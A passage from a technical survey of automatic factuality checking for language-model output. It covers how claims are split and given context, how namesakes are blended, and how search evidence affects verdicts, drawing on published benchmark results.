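They also have a quick measure of completeness: the share of the names, dates and numbers in the source that appear in at least one claim. To illustrate its limits, they use a sentence about Albert Einstein that a model splits into two claims, the second being "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." Every name and date still appears, so the split gets a perfect score, but nobody could check the second claim without knowing who "He" is. A separate test has to detect the pronoun before a rule replaces it with "Albert Einstein".

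### Adding context without overloading the claim

Replacing a pronoun with a name is often not enough to make a claim checkable on its own. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that includes a claim about a medal. Her name alone doesn't identify her, so the claim also needs to describe her as "the Swedish footballer". Adding her birth date and club would identify her more precisely, but few articles about her medals would confirm those details, so the claim could fail for lack of evidence.

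They define the best version as one that gives just enough context. Let *M* be the set of rewrites that all pin down the intended meaning, and let *E*(*m*) be the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*. The best rewrite is:

m* = argmax |E(m)|, over all m in M

In words, it is the unambiguous version of the claim that the most documents support. Nobody can count all those documents, so Gunjal and Durrett use two prompts instead. With the first, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the claim's subject and any other people it can find in its training knowledge with the same name. If there are several, it chooses a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or birth year. The second prompt adds that detail to the claim, using the original answer as context. This adds nothing to a claim about J. Robert Oppenheimer but might add the profession to one about Charles Osgood.

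The method's weak point is its first prompt, because the model may not know that an obscure person shares a name with someone else. Metropolitansky and Larson also object that the method can introduce errors by relying on the model's memory, and that it forces the model to resolve every ambiguity.

Gunjal and Durrett used artificial evidence to measure the harm from adding too much context to a claim. In one example, a model had rewritten "The album was released in 2018" to say that the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released in 2018. They generated an article that confirmed the date but left out that the album was a compilation. If the article supported the short claim but not the long one, the extra detail might be the cause, so they read those cases to decide whether the detail had been necessary.

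SAFE's rewriting prompt added a harmful extra detail to 1.7% of claims, compared with 9.6% for a simpler prompt. Even the lower rate could affect one or two claims in a biography that contains dozens.

The opposite mistake was more common when people shared a name. Gunjal and Durrett read 25 claims from biographies of such people, as rewritten by each method:

| Rewriting method | Right amount of context | Too much | Still ambiguous |
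|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE's prompt | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Simple prompt | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Molecular Facts | 52% | 24% | 24% |

The test covered only 25 claims, and the names were deliberately difficult, but even the method designed for this problem got the balance right only about half the time.

#### Keeping the claim and its context apart

Another option is to give the verifier two versions of each claim. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses one prompt to produce both a small claim and a version with context. The verifier reads both but is instructed to judge only the small one. For Lund, it would judge "She advised on the film" and use "Maria Lund advised on the film Cold Water" only to identify her and the film.

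Checking the original claim and using the expanded version only as context helps when the added details are wrong. In one biography, a model expanded "He began his wrestling career" to name the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but gave him another wrestler's real name. The verifier rejected the expanded claim on its own, but accepted the original claim with the expanded version as context.

Wanner and colleagues tested the method on the biographies from the FActScore data. The average score was 35.9 with the small claims alone, 47.7 with only the expanded versions, and 51.6 with both. Nearly all the verdicts that changed when the expanded versions were added to the small claims went from "false" to "true".

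About half of the claims that passed only after expansion had a pronoun replaced, which suggests that pronouns cause the verifier to make mistakes even when it has the right person's article.

But a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, and Wanner and colleagues don't compare the new verdicts with human labels. In one of their examples, the claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family failed at first, then passed in a version that calls him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. He is actually Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier accepted a false detail along with the true claim.

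Expanding claims also creates duplicates. When Wanner and colleagues added context to whole sentences before splitting them, they got 45 claims per biography, but only 24 remained after they filtered out repetition. The set for one biography of Dr. Dre still had several versions of the claim that he was a rapper. Removing duplicates lowered the average FActScore for this order of steps from 44.6 to 40.9, so counting easy facts repeatedly had raised the earlier score.

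#### Attaching details as qualifiers

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give each detail its own place instead. A simple claim becomes a subject, a relation and an object. A more complex claim has the same core, with qualifiers attached for details such as time, place or cause. The sentence about Lund's medal would become:

- **Core:** Maria Lund – won – Strand Medal
- **Time:** 1988
- **Reason:** her work on sea ice

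The verifier receives all three parts together, so it has the context, and it marks which part is wrong. Each part counts as one unit in the score. If only the year were wrong, this sentence would score 2/3. It would score 1/2 if split into two atomic claims, or 0 if treated as a single claim.

On 157 ChatGPT biographies, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as the model, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 points on average. The average difference was 9.0 points for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses cores without qualifiers. TriQua's difference rose to 9.2 points when Liu and colleagues scored each claim as a whole, so the partial credit accounts for the improvement. However, the human scores also count small facts separately, which favours any method that does the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that checking each part can make the verifier too strict.

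### Why audits of extraction disagree

Liu and colleagues also had two models judge the claims from TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker. On biographies, the models judged at least 97% of each method's claims to be understandable on their own. This is hard to reconcile with Gunjal and Durrett's finding that 76% of SAFE's rewrites were ambiguous, or with Metropolitansky and Larson's finding that adding context changed the verdict on one claim in eight.

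Much of the gap comes from differences in definition. The judges in Liu and colleagues' test looked for unresolved references, such as a pronoun whose meaning the source makes clear, and did not penalise ambiguity already in the source. "Ann Jansson won a medal" could pass this test but fail Gunjal and Durrett's. The test material also differs, since Gunjal and Durrett chose names that several people share.

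Even under a single definition, results are worse on harder text. On answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, the share of faithful claims fell to between 91% and 98.5%, depending on the method and the judge. RefChecker's share fell the most, probably because abstract statements don't fit into a subject, a relation and an object. The judgments are also uncertain, since the two judge models had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only about 0.4 when checking TriQua's claims for misused qualifiers.

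People also don't agree on the right list of claims. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote detailed guidelines for extracting facts from German administrative documents. Two people independently annotated three of the documents, and seven language models extracted facts from 800 using the same guidelines. Software then matched facts with similar meanings to measure how much the lists overlapped.

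Agreement on how to split text into claims was "highly variable" between people, between models, and between people and models, even after several revisions of the guidelines. Some annotators split "The dog was brown and very tall" into two facts and others didn't. They also disagreed about whether each claim should repeat a shared condition, such as the age limit in a rule that lists three benefits for people over 65. Repeating the age limit makes the claims longer, but each claim is false without it.

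Three documents is a small sample for measuring human agreement, and official rules contain more conditions than biographies do. But the result helps explain how an audit can find nearly every claim faithful even when annotators disagree about which claims to list. For example, "The dog was brown" and "The dog was brown and very tall" both follow from the text, so both count as faithful.

### When every claim is true but the text is false

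Checking claims one by one can miss an error in how the answer combines them, even when the claims are extracted perfectly. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley written by a Llama 2 model. The biography combines the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of a man in American football (1970), both named Dick Hanley. Every claim in it has support in one of the two men's Wikipedia articles, so its FActScore is 100%, but the person it describes never existed.

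To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave five language models passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. The four open models tended to blend different people into one, while ChatGPT did much better.

Their alternative score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's article only. If an answer has *n* claims in groups *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, and *C*ᵢ is the article chosen for group *A*ᵢ, the score is:

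D-FActScore = (1/n) × Σᵢ (number of claims in Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports)

Suppose the encyclopaedia also had an article on another Maria Lund, who advised on Cold Water but never studied sea ice. If the checker could use either article, all five claims in the original answer would pass. D-FActScore would treat the claims as one group, match it to the scientist, and score the answer 4/5. In a real example, a biography of John Hemming combined details about three people, and its score fell from 100% to 71% with D-FActScore. A text that clearly separated two men called Joseph F. Smith scored 87% with either method, because its claims formed two groups.

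When human annotators applied both FActScore and D-FActScore to biographies written by Llama and Tulu, another open model, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower. The names in these biographies were chosen to be difficult, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary names.

Adding context to the claims can catch some of these errors without any grouping. A verifier would accept "Maria Lund advised on the film Cold Water" because of the second Lund, but it should reject "Maria Lund, the sea-ice scientist, advised on the film Cold Water". Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. Of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, the verifier caught 22.4% without added context, 31.9% with SAFE's rewriting and 38.8% with Molecular Facts.

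## How finely to split a text, and whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting an answer lets a checker give partial credit, but it can lose context and hide mistakes in how the facts fit together. Researchers can test whether splitting improves verdicts by comparing results with and without it, using the same text, evidence and verifier.

Splitting a text into claims allows a separate search for each claim and makes each verdict depend on a single fact. For example, the sentence "Maria Lund, born in Oslo in 1951, won the Strand Medal in 1988 for her work on sea ice" contains four facts. A verifier that judges the whole sentence has to confirm all four at once, and it may overlook a wrong birth year if everything else matches. A web search for the whole sentence may also return only pages about the medal.

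The case against finer splitting is that each extra claim gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it judges each of the five claims in the original answer about Lund correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that all five verdicts are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With 20 claims, it would be 36%.

How much this matters depends on how the checker combines the verdicts. Several of the experiments below need one verdict for a whole passage, so they use a strict rule that counts the passage as supported only if every claim in it is supported. If all five claims about Lund were true, this rule would wrongly reject the answer 23% of the time. If one were false, the rule would wrongly accept the answer only if the verifier missed the false claim and passed the other four, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%. Splitting under the strict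 rule therefore catches most false passages but also rejects many true ones.

Factual precision is less sensitive to verifier errors because it averages the verdicts. With the same verifier, a completely true answer would score 0.95 on average whether it had five claims or fifty. A real verifier's mistakes aren't independent, though. If it confuses Lund with someone of the same name, it may get all five claims wrong.

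### Different splitters give different scores

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and colleagues reused the biographies of 500 people that 12 models had written for the FActScore study. Changing only the splitting method changed the biographies' FActScores.

To compare the methods, they counted how many claims per biography the original sentences supported. A prompt from WiCE, an earlier fact-checking dataset, produced 20.0 supported claims, FActScore's prompt about 32, and their own prompt 42.3. Their prompt follows Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact is a property of one thing or a relation between things. It would split "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" into four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation. A coarser method might produce "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician", which would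 be judged false because he was English, even though he was a mathematician.

Wanner and colleagues prefer the method with the highest count, since it covers more of the text in smaller pieces. But the count doesn't penalise repetition, so it can't show when a method has split too far.

Models also tend to split more finely than people do. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of them.

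Mistakes in splitting may affect scores less than the choice of claim size does. Kartáč and colleagues examined how their veterinary checker had split 120 randomly chosen segments and found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or an unresolved pronoun. When they corrected these splits by hand and ran the checker again, the scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120.

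### Comparing verdicts with and without splitting

*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, compared checking whole claims against a document with checking the same claims split into two to four facts, using the strict rule to combine the verdicts. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed results for specialised checkers. It also multiplied the time and cost by two to four, so the paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. But the verifiers had the same document in both conditions, so the comparison didn't test whether splitting helps find better evidence.

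Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, investigated why splitting had improved results in some earlier studies and worsened them in others. Later papers mainly cite their findings that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones, because the shorter claims are simpler, and that splitting too finely adds noise that can cancel the benefit.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the 2024 figures. For long answers by Microsoft Copilot, FActScore's prompt produced about 73 claims per answer and VeriScore's produced 28. Balanced accuracy was 50.2% with FActScore's claims and 52.2% with VeriScore's. This measure averages the share of supported answers that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported answers that it rejects. Guessing would give 50%, so neither way of splitting led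 to a useful verdict on the answer as a whole.

#### Splitting the evidence as well

The results may be mixed because splitting a claim does little good unless the evidence is split too. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label.

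Qwen3-14B judged whether each original rumour was true or false. The table shows its F1, averaged over the true and false rumours, with different information in the prompt:

| Information given with the rumour | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no splitting | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
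| Sub-claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

Only the last setup was clearly better than not splitting, with a gain of about 0.06. But in that setup the model received the human verdict on every sub-claim, which no automatic checker would have. When it received the same carefully matched evidence without the verdicts, it did slightly worse than with no splitting. The gain is therefore an upper limit on what splitting could achieve if a checker found the right evidence for every sub-claim and judged each one correctly.

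Akhter and colleagues then replaced the human verdicts with Qwen's own on a smaller test set. F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence but 0.434 with all the evidence repeated. Repeating all the evidence seems to make the model's mistakes on sub-claims much more harmful. The matched evidence still came from human annotators, so even 0.596 is optimistic.

Splitting did not help on two other datasets, which had neither human verdicts on sub-claims nor matched evidence. It lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and made no significant difference on a set of claims about COVID-19.

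Their advice to favour verifiers that choose "unverified" when in doubt has weaker support. It rests on a comparison between Qwen and a smaller model, which chose "unverified" for 35% of sub-claims, against Qwen's 16%. With matched evidence, the smaller model's verdicts led to an F1 of 0.584, slightly below Qwen's 0.596, and the result varied widely between runs. The smaller model also caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen caught 31%.

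#### Claims with numbers

*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) tested splitting on real-world claims about quantities and dates. A Llama model reasoned about each claim ten times, and the final verdict came from either a majority vote or a second model that chose the best attempt. In one version, the prompt also broke the claim into yes-or-no questions.

When the second model chose the best attempt, splitting lowered the average F1 from 53.2 to 51.8. With majority voting, splitting made almost no difference (46.2 without, 46.4 with). The losses were in claims labelled "conflicting", which the evidence partly supports and partly contradicts. F1 for these claims fell from 40.3 to 35.2 when the second model chose the best attempt.

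Chungkham and colleagues attribute the losses to questions about side issues, which can draw the model away from correct reasoning. They had already seen models make this kind of mistake without splitting. In one case, the claim was that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had reached over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed this, and another gave the total as 3,718 million US dollars. The model treated the two amounts as contradictory, although they are roughly equal. Each additional question about such a claim gives the model another chance to make this kind of mistake. Still, a drop of 1.5 points with a single model is too small to show that splitting generally makes verdicts on numerical claims worse.

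### Matching the claim size to the verifier

If splitting helps some verifiers and not others, the best claim size may depend on the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured claim size as:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four facts has 2. Repeatedly joining pairs of human-checked claims from the FActScore data produced claims of different sizes. Splitting single facts further produced smaller statements, some of them trivial, such as "String exists", about a poetry collection called *The String*.

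They then measured each verifier's confidence, the difference between the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". With retrieved passages as evidence, a Llama 3 model was most confident about claims with one fact, while a T5 model trained on the FActScore data was most confident about claims with four. A splitter designed to always produce one-fact claims therefore suits the Llama 3 model better than the T5 model.

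Their solution, dynamic decomposition, uses a small model to decide whether to split each claim in two or leave it alone. This model learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward:

reward = average confidence in the new claims − confidence in the old claim

For example, suppose the verifier gives "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988 for her work on sea ice" a 70% chance of being true and a 30% chance of being false. Its confidence is the difference, 0.40. Suppose the sentence is then split into a claim about the year and a claim about the reason, and the verifier's confidence is 0.90 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The average is 0.75, so the reward is the increase in confidence, 0.35. The model learns to split claims like this one, and to stop when further splitting no longer raises confidence.

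The weakness is that a verifier can be confident and wrong. On PerplexityAI's claims with two or four facts, dynamic decomposition improved accuracy by 0.12 on average over four fixed splitters. On ChatGPT's claims, averaging the published figures in the same way gives a drop of about 0.11, although Lu and colleagues call the change negligible. For ChatGPT claims with four facts and retrieved evidence, dynamic decomposition's accuracy was 0.652, compared with 0.844 for FActScore's splitter. Lu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's claims were too hard for the verifier. The gain on PerplexityAI's claims and the loss on ChatGPT's nearly cancel out.

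Their figures also show that very fine splitting can do very badly under the strict rule, which fails a claim if any piece is rejected. For PerplexityAI claims that already contained only one fact, a verifier with retrieved evidence was 76% accurate after WiCE's coarse splitter and 24% accurate after the Russell-inspired one. The Russell-inspired splitter produces more pieces, so the verifier has more chances to reject one.

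#### Training the splitter itself

Dynamic decomposition learns when to split, but an existing model writes the new claims. Magomere and colleagues train the splitter itself, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For each sentence, it finds the verifiable part, resolves references, identifies relations such as cause or comparison that the claims must preserve, and then writes the claims.

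The training has two stages. The splitter first imitates about 13,700 examples written by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward that adds three scores between 0 and 1:

reward = format score + verifier score + checklist score

The format score is for output that software can read. For the checklist score, another model judges whether each claim is verifiable, relevant and complete, and adds nothing to the source. The verifier score measures how close the verifier comes to the known label of the original sentence:

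verifier score = 1 − (p − label)²

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the individual claims, and the label is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one. Suppose an unsupported sentence contains two claims, one true and one false. If the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, p is about 0.44 and the score is 0.81. If the splitter had left the sentence whole and the verifier had given it 0.80, the score would have been 0.36. The reward is therefore higher for splits that expose the false part.

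Magomere and colleagues compared splitters on six sets of texts, ranging from single sentences to long answers:

| Splitter | Average claims per text | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.4% |

The two methods that produced around eight claims did better than those that produced far more or far fewer. Claim size may not be the only reason, because dynamic decomposition ran with a different verifier and the prompts differ in other ways too. There was also no test without splitting, so the results don't show whether splitting is worthwhile.

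The long Copilot answers were also harder to judge than the averages show. With dynamic decomposition, the verifier accepted 94% of the supported answers but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones, probably because the method left most answers nearly whole. With the trained splitter, it accepted 61% of the supported answers and rejected 50% of the unsupported ones, which is more even, but balanced accuracy was still only 55.5%.

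Part of the experiment shows why the checklist is necessary. When the splitter was trained without examples to imitate first, and its reward included only the format and verifier scores, it began producing very coarse claims, about 1.5 per text on PerplexityAI's sentences. It did well on that kind of text, but on a different dataset of general-knowledge answers its F1 was 64.9, below the untrained model's 68.6.

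### Splitting only the complicated sentences

*ElementCheck* describes a checker that keeps each sentence whole unless its structure looks complicated. A language model lists the people, places, dates and other things in the sentence, and links the pairs that the sentence connects. For the sentence about Lund's birth and medal, the links might be:

- Lund – Oslo
- Lund – 1951
- Lund – Strand Medal
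- Strand Medal – 1988
- Strand Medal – sea ice

Software then counts the links separating each pair of items. Getting from Oslo to 1988 takes three links, through Lund and the medal, and no pair is further apart. The checker judges a sentence without splitting it if all the items are connected and no two are more than three links apart, so the Lund sentence just qualifies.

For a more complicated sentence, the verifier judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If any link is refuted, the whole sentence counts as refuted. If the evidence leaves some links undecided, the checker turns them into new claims with the necessary context, searches again and judges those claims.

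With GPT-4o-mini as the model, ElementCheck used 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 45 and 34 for VeriScore. On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, they separated supported from unsupported statements about equally well, with a balanced accuracy of 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore. ElementCheck did better when the verifier also had to distinguish refuted statements from those with too little evidence (57.1% compared with 51.8%).

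Most of the checker's accuracy seems to come from the second search. Without it, balanced accuracy was 55.3%, and the checker caught only 16% of unsupported sentences. When the checker could search a second time for any sentence, balanced accuracy rose to 70.5%, and it caught 52%. Restricting the second search to complicated sentences cut its use from 59% of sentences to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy.

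The link structure itself adds little. In a separate test, each selection rule sent 37% of the sentences to the more detailed check. Choosing them by their links gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with 65.1% to 65.7% for choosing by sentence length, by the number of items, or at random. A simpler rule might therefore save nearly as much work with almost the same accuracy.

### Choosing a claim size

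Fine splitting is most useful for measuring how much of a long text is true, or for showing a reader which parts are wrong. A biography with dozens of names and dates suits it best, but even there splitting should stop once each claim states one meaningful fact. Claims such as "String exists" add work and chances for error without adding information.

Coarser claims are safer when details depend on each other, as in comparisons, causal claims and rules with conditions. VeriScore's unit of one event with its details is a reasonable default for mixed text, and the results with around eight claims per text are consistent with this. When searches are expensive, a checker can start with whole sentences and split only those that are still in doubt after the first search.

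Splitting a short statement has little benefit when a relevant document is already available and the user needs only one verdict, especially with strong verifiers, which benefit less from simpler claims. Numerical claims are worth checking whole first, so that the verifier can compare the amounts and dates together.

The best size for a claim varies with the verifier and the text, so anyone building a checker should compare whole sentences, coarse claims and fine claims on a labelled sample of the text it will check. They should count true statements wrongly rejected separately from false statements missed, because finer splitting can miss fewer false statements while rejecting more true ones.

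## Finding evidence for each claim

A verifier can only judge a claim against the evidence it receives. If the search misses the right page or returns a wrong one, even a perfect verifier may reject a true claim (a false rejection) or accept a false one (a false acceptance).

False rejections distort the score of a mostly accurate answer more than false acceptances do, because most of its claims are true. If 90 of an answer's 100 claims are true, wrongly rejecting a tenth of the true claims lowers the score by nine points, while wrongly accepting a tenth of the false ones raises it by only one. False acceptances matter more when most of the claims are false.

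### How retrieval errors change verdicts

Suppose again that Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988 and advised on the film Cold Water. A search for evidence could go wrong in several ways:

| Retrieval error | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't cover the claim | Lund's article doesn't mention the film | False rejection |
| The snippet is too short | It names Lund as a medal winner but cuts off before the year | False rejection |
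| The results repeat one another | Five pages copy a short biography that leaves out the film | False rejection |
| The source is wrong | A blog gives the year of the medal as 1989 | Either |
| A language model wrote the source | A page contains the same invented award as the answer | False acceptance |
| The fact has changed | An old page names Lund as head of an institute she has since left | Either |
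| The page is about a namesake | It gives another Maria Lund's birth year | Either |

Missing information can make the verifier reject true claims but not accept false ones, as long as the verifier relies on the evidence and not on its memory. False claims that the source doesn't cover also get the verdict "not supported", which is correct only by luck.

Wrong information can cause both errors. The blog that gives 1989 would make a checker reject the true year and accept the false one. The old page about the institute would make it reject an answer that names the new head and accept an outdated one.

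*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes a test that creates some of these errors on purpose. Software deletes random sentences from the evidence, deletes the sentences closest in meaning to the claim, changes details in those sentences, or replaces sentences with unrelated ones. It makes each kind of change at two levels of severity, producing eight damaged versions to compare with the original. If a verifier still accepts a claim after the relevant sentences are deleted, it is probably relying on what it learned in training.

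### One source or the whole web

Relying on one article can lead a fact-checker to reject true claims. In Lanny Flaherty's biography, FActScore rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Retrieving more passages from Flaherty's article wouldn't help, because only the film's page names the director.

A search of all of Wikipedia could find the film's page, but only if the claim identifies the film. Zhao and colleagues point out that a claim such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" doesn't identify it. A broad search for that claim could return a page about any film Hackford made. If the biography had credited him with someone else's film, the checker might accept the false claim. Widening the search therefore makes it more important to resolve references such as "the film" before searching.

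The BAFE checker searches the web only for claims that a Wikipedia page doesn't support. The claim about Hackford would fail the Wikipedia check, which uses a verifier built on LLaMA. GPT-4o-mini would then rewrite the claim so that it makes sense on its own and write one Google query. A verifier would compare the rewritten claim with the titles and snippets of the top five results and should accept the claim. If it didn't, BAFE would count the claim as an error.

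The web search can only turn rejections into acceptances, because BAFE never rechecks a claim that passed the Wikipedia check. If 30% of true claims fail the Wikipedia check and 10% of those also fail the web search, only 3% of true claims are rejected. But if a false claim has an independent 5% chance of passing each check, its overall chance of being accepted is almost 10%.

This tradeoff works well for biographies in which most claims are true, and BAFE agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE or FActScore did. It would work less well for a model that invents most of its facts. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that Wikipedia and Google may lack specialised knowledge, and suggest adding sources such as journal articles.

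*FactAlign* (2024) uses a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with the original SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. The paper concludes that the change made very little difference.

But a high correlation doesn't mean the scores are the same. If the Wikipedia version rejected exactly five more claims in every answer, the correlation would still be 1. These figures support using the cheaper version to rank answers, but not to estimate how many of their claims are true.

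#### Checking against the cited page

When an answer includes citations, a checker could use only the cited pages as evidence. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters for deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. Its checker first compares a claim with the pages cited for it. If those pages don't support the claim, the checker searches everything else the agent retrieved.

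One study tested six agents on 100 tasks, most chosen because other agents had made many errors on them. Depending on the agent, 7.5% to 21.4% of claims were supported only by a page the agent had retrieved but not cited for that claim. Another 10% to 15% had no support at all.

Salesforce's agent had the highest share of wrongly cited claims. If those count as failures, 32% of its claims were unsupported, which is the more useful figure for someone who wants to follow the citations. 11% of its claims had no support anywhere, which is more useful for judging how much the agent made up.

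### Writing the query

VeriScore uses each claim unchanged as the search query, which takes little compute and adds no new mistakes. SAFE and BAFE have a model write the query. The model can choose better search terms, but it can also leave out an important detail.

A search for the exact claim may favour pages that repeat it. If an answer wrongly says "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1989", searching for that sentence could put a blog with the same mistake at the top of the results. A search for "Strand Medal winners" doesn't favour pages that give a particular year.

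Most checkers look for support in one source, so they miss contradicting evidence in others. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a more systematic remedy. Its checker searches Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of medical research, for both the claim and its negation. It then compares the model's confidence in the claim across the three sources to see how much they disagree.

A checker can also search less often than once per claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes one that searches once per sentence, then gives a single model the whole answer and all the evidence. The drawback is that the model has to match the evidence to the claims.

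### When more searches don't help

Zhao and colleagues describe two cases in which SAFE's five searches per claim didn't prevent an error. Both were false rejections.

The first claim, that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, is true. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The 50 nominations were for awards of all kinds, but they appear just before "Academy Awards" in the snippet. SAFE counted them all as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim.

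BAFE's single search also returned that snippet, plus one from Wikipedia containing "four nominations at the 76th Academy Awards". SAFE keeps the top three results from each search, while BAFE keeps five. In this case, keeping more results from one search was more useful than running several similar searches.

The second claim was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. SAFE found snippets describing him as an actor, comedian and theatre director, but none about his stage career. Some included the note "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the search terms. A verifier could mistake this note for evidence against the claim.

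BAFE accepted the claim without a web search, because Gasalla's Wikipedia page describes his theatre work from 1964 onwards. BAFE also deletes the "Missing" notes from its search results and includes each page's title, which SAFE leaves out. The title can show whether a snippet is about the right person or film.

Two cases chosen to illustrate a new checker suggest that the quality and variety of search results matter more than the number of searches, but they can't show how common these errors are.

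### Snippets or whole pages

A checker can avoid the problem of short snippets by opening the pages. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first has a model judge the claims the model is confident about, without any search. It then uses each remaining claim as a Google query and downloads the full text of the pages it finds. These pages averaged 7,054 words, compared with 24 for a snippet.

Giving the verifier all this text would be slow and expensive, so FaStfact splits the pages into chunks and gives it only the highest-scoring ones. It scores them with BM25, a standard formula that gives higher scores to text that shares words with the query, especially rare words.

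Wan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a false claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore found ten snippets with growth figures for various years and markets, but none covered the whole period, so it returned "not enough evidence". FaStfact found a web page with a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. It returned "refuted", matching the human label.

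If a score treats "refuted" and "not enough evidence" the same, using full pages to check a false claim makes a difference only if the user wants to know which claims are actually wrong. Full pages would have more effect on a true claim whose support appears only in a table.

FaStfact's reasoning in this case was also flawed, though its verdict was correct. The verifier calculated that yearly growth fell from 59% to 14%, and rejected the claim because growth was not a consistent 27%. But annual growth over several years is often given as an average. The average rate that turns 297 million into 1,424 million over five years is about 37%, so the claim is still false. If the claim had said 37%, the verifier would have wrongly rejected it by the same reasoning.

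Eight of the ten chunks of evidence came from the same web page, so the verifier had at most three independent sources. According to that page, manufacturers shipped 43 billion smartphones in 2023, but its own table gives sales of about 1.3 billion for that year. The table was good enough to refute the claim about growth, but the 43 billion figure could have led to a wrong verdict on a claim about 2023.

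Other checkers that open pages differ in how much text they keep. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a system that retrieves five pages per claim, splits them into chunks of four sentences, and keeps only the best chunk. This leaves little text to process, but a single chunk can't show that two pages disagree.

#### A test that favours snippets

*ElementCheck* reports a direct comparison, using GPT-4o-mini to judge sentences from long answers. The checker received 10 snippets, 20 snippets, or the best five chunks from five full pages. In this test, it searched only once for each sentence:

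| Evidence | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | 94.5% | 16.1% | 55.3% |
| 20 snippets | 97.0% | 10.9% | 53.9% |
| Chunks from 5 pages | 93.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% |

Doubling the number of snippets reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances, because the verifier had more text that could look like support. Chunks from full pages gave worse results on both measures. The three options ranked in the same order when the checker could rewrite doubtful claims and search again, with balanced accuracies of 70.5%, 67.0% and 65.6%.

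The paper also reports a test in which FaStfact used ten snippets instead of full pages, with the rest of the checker unchanged. The switch did not reduce balanced accuracy, which went from 64.3% to 65.0%.

This result is more convincing than the smartphone example because it covers thousands of sentences and changes only the evidence. Full pages may still be useful, though, since GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model and a stronger verifier might make better use of them. Ranking by shared words may also pick the wrong chunks, because a table of sales figures shares few words with a sentence about growth.

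A sensible compromise is to start with snippets and open the pages only for claims the snippets leave undecided, which limits the extra text.

### When sources disagree

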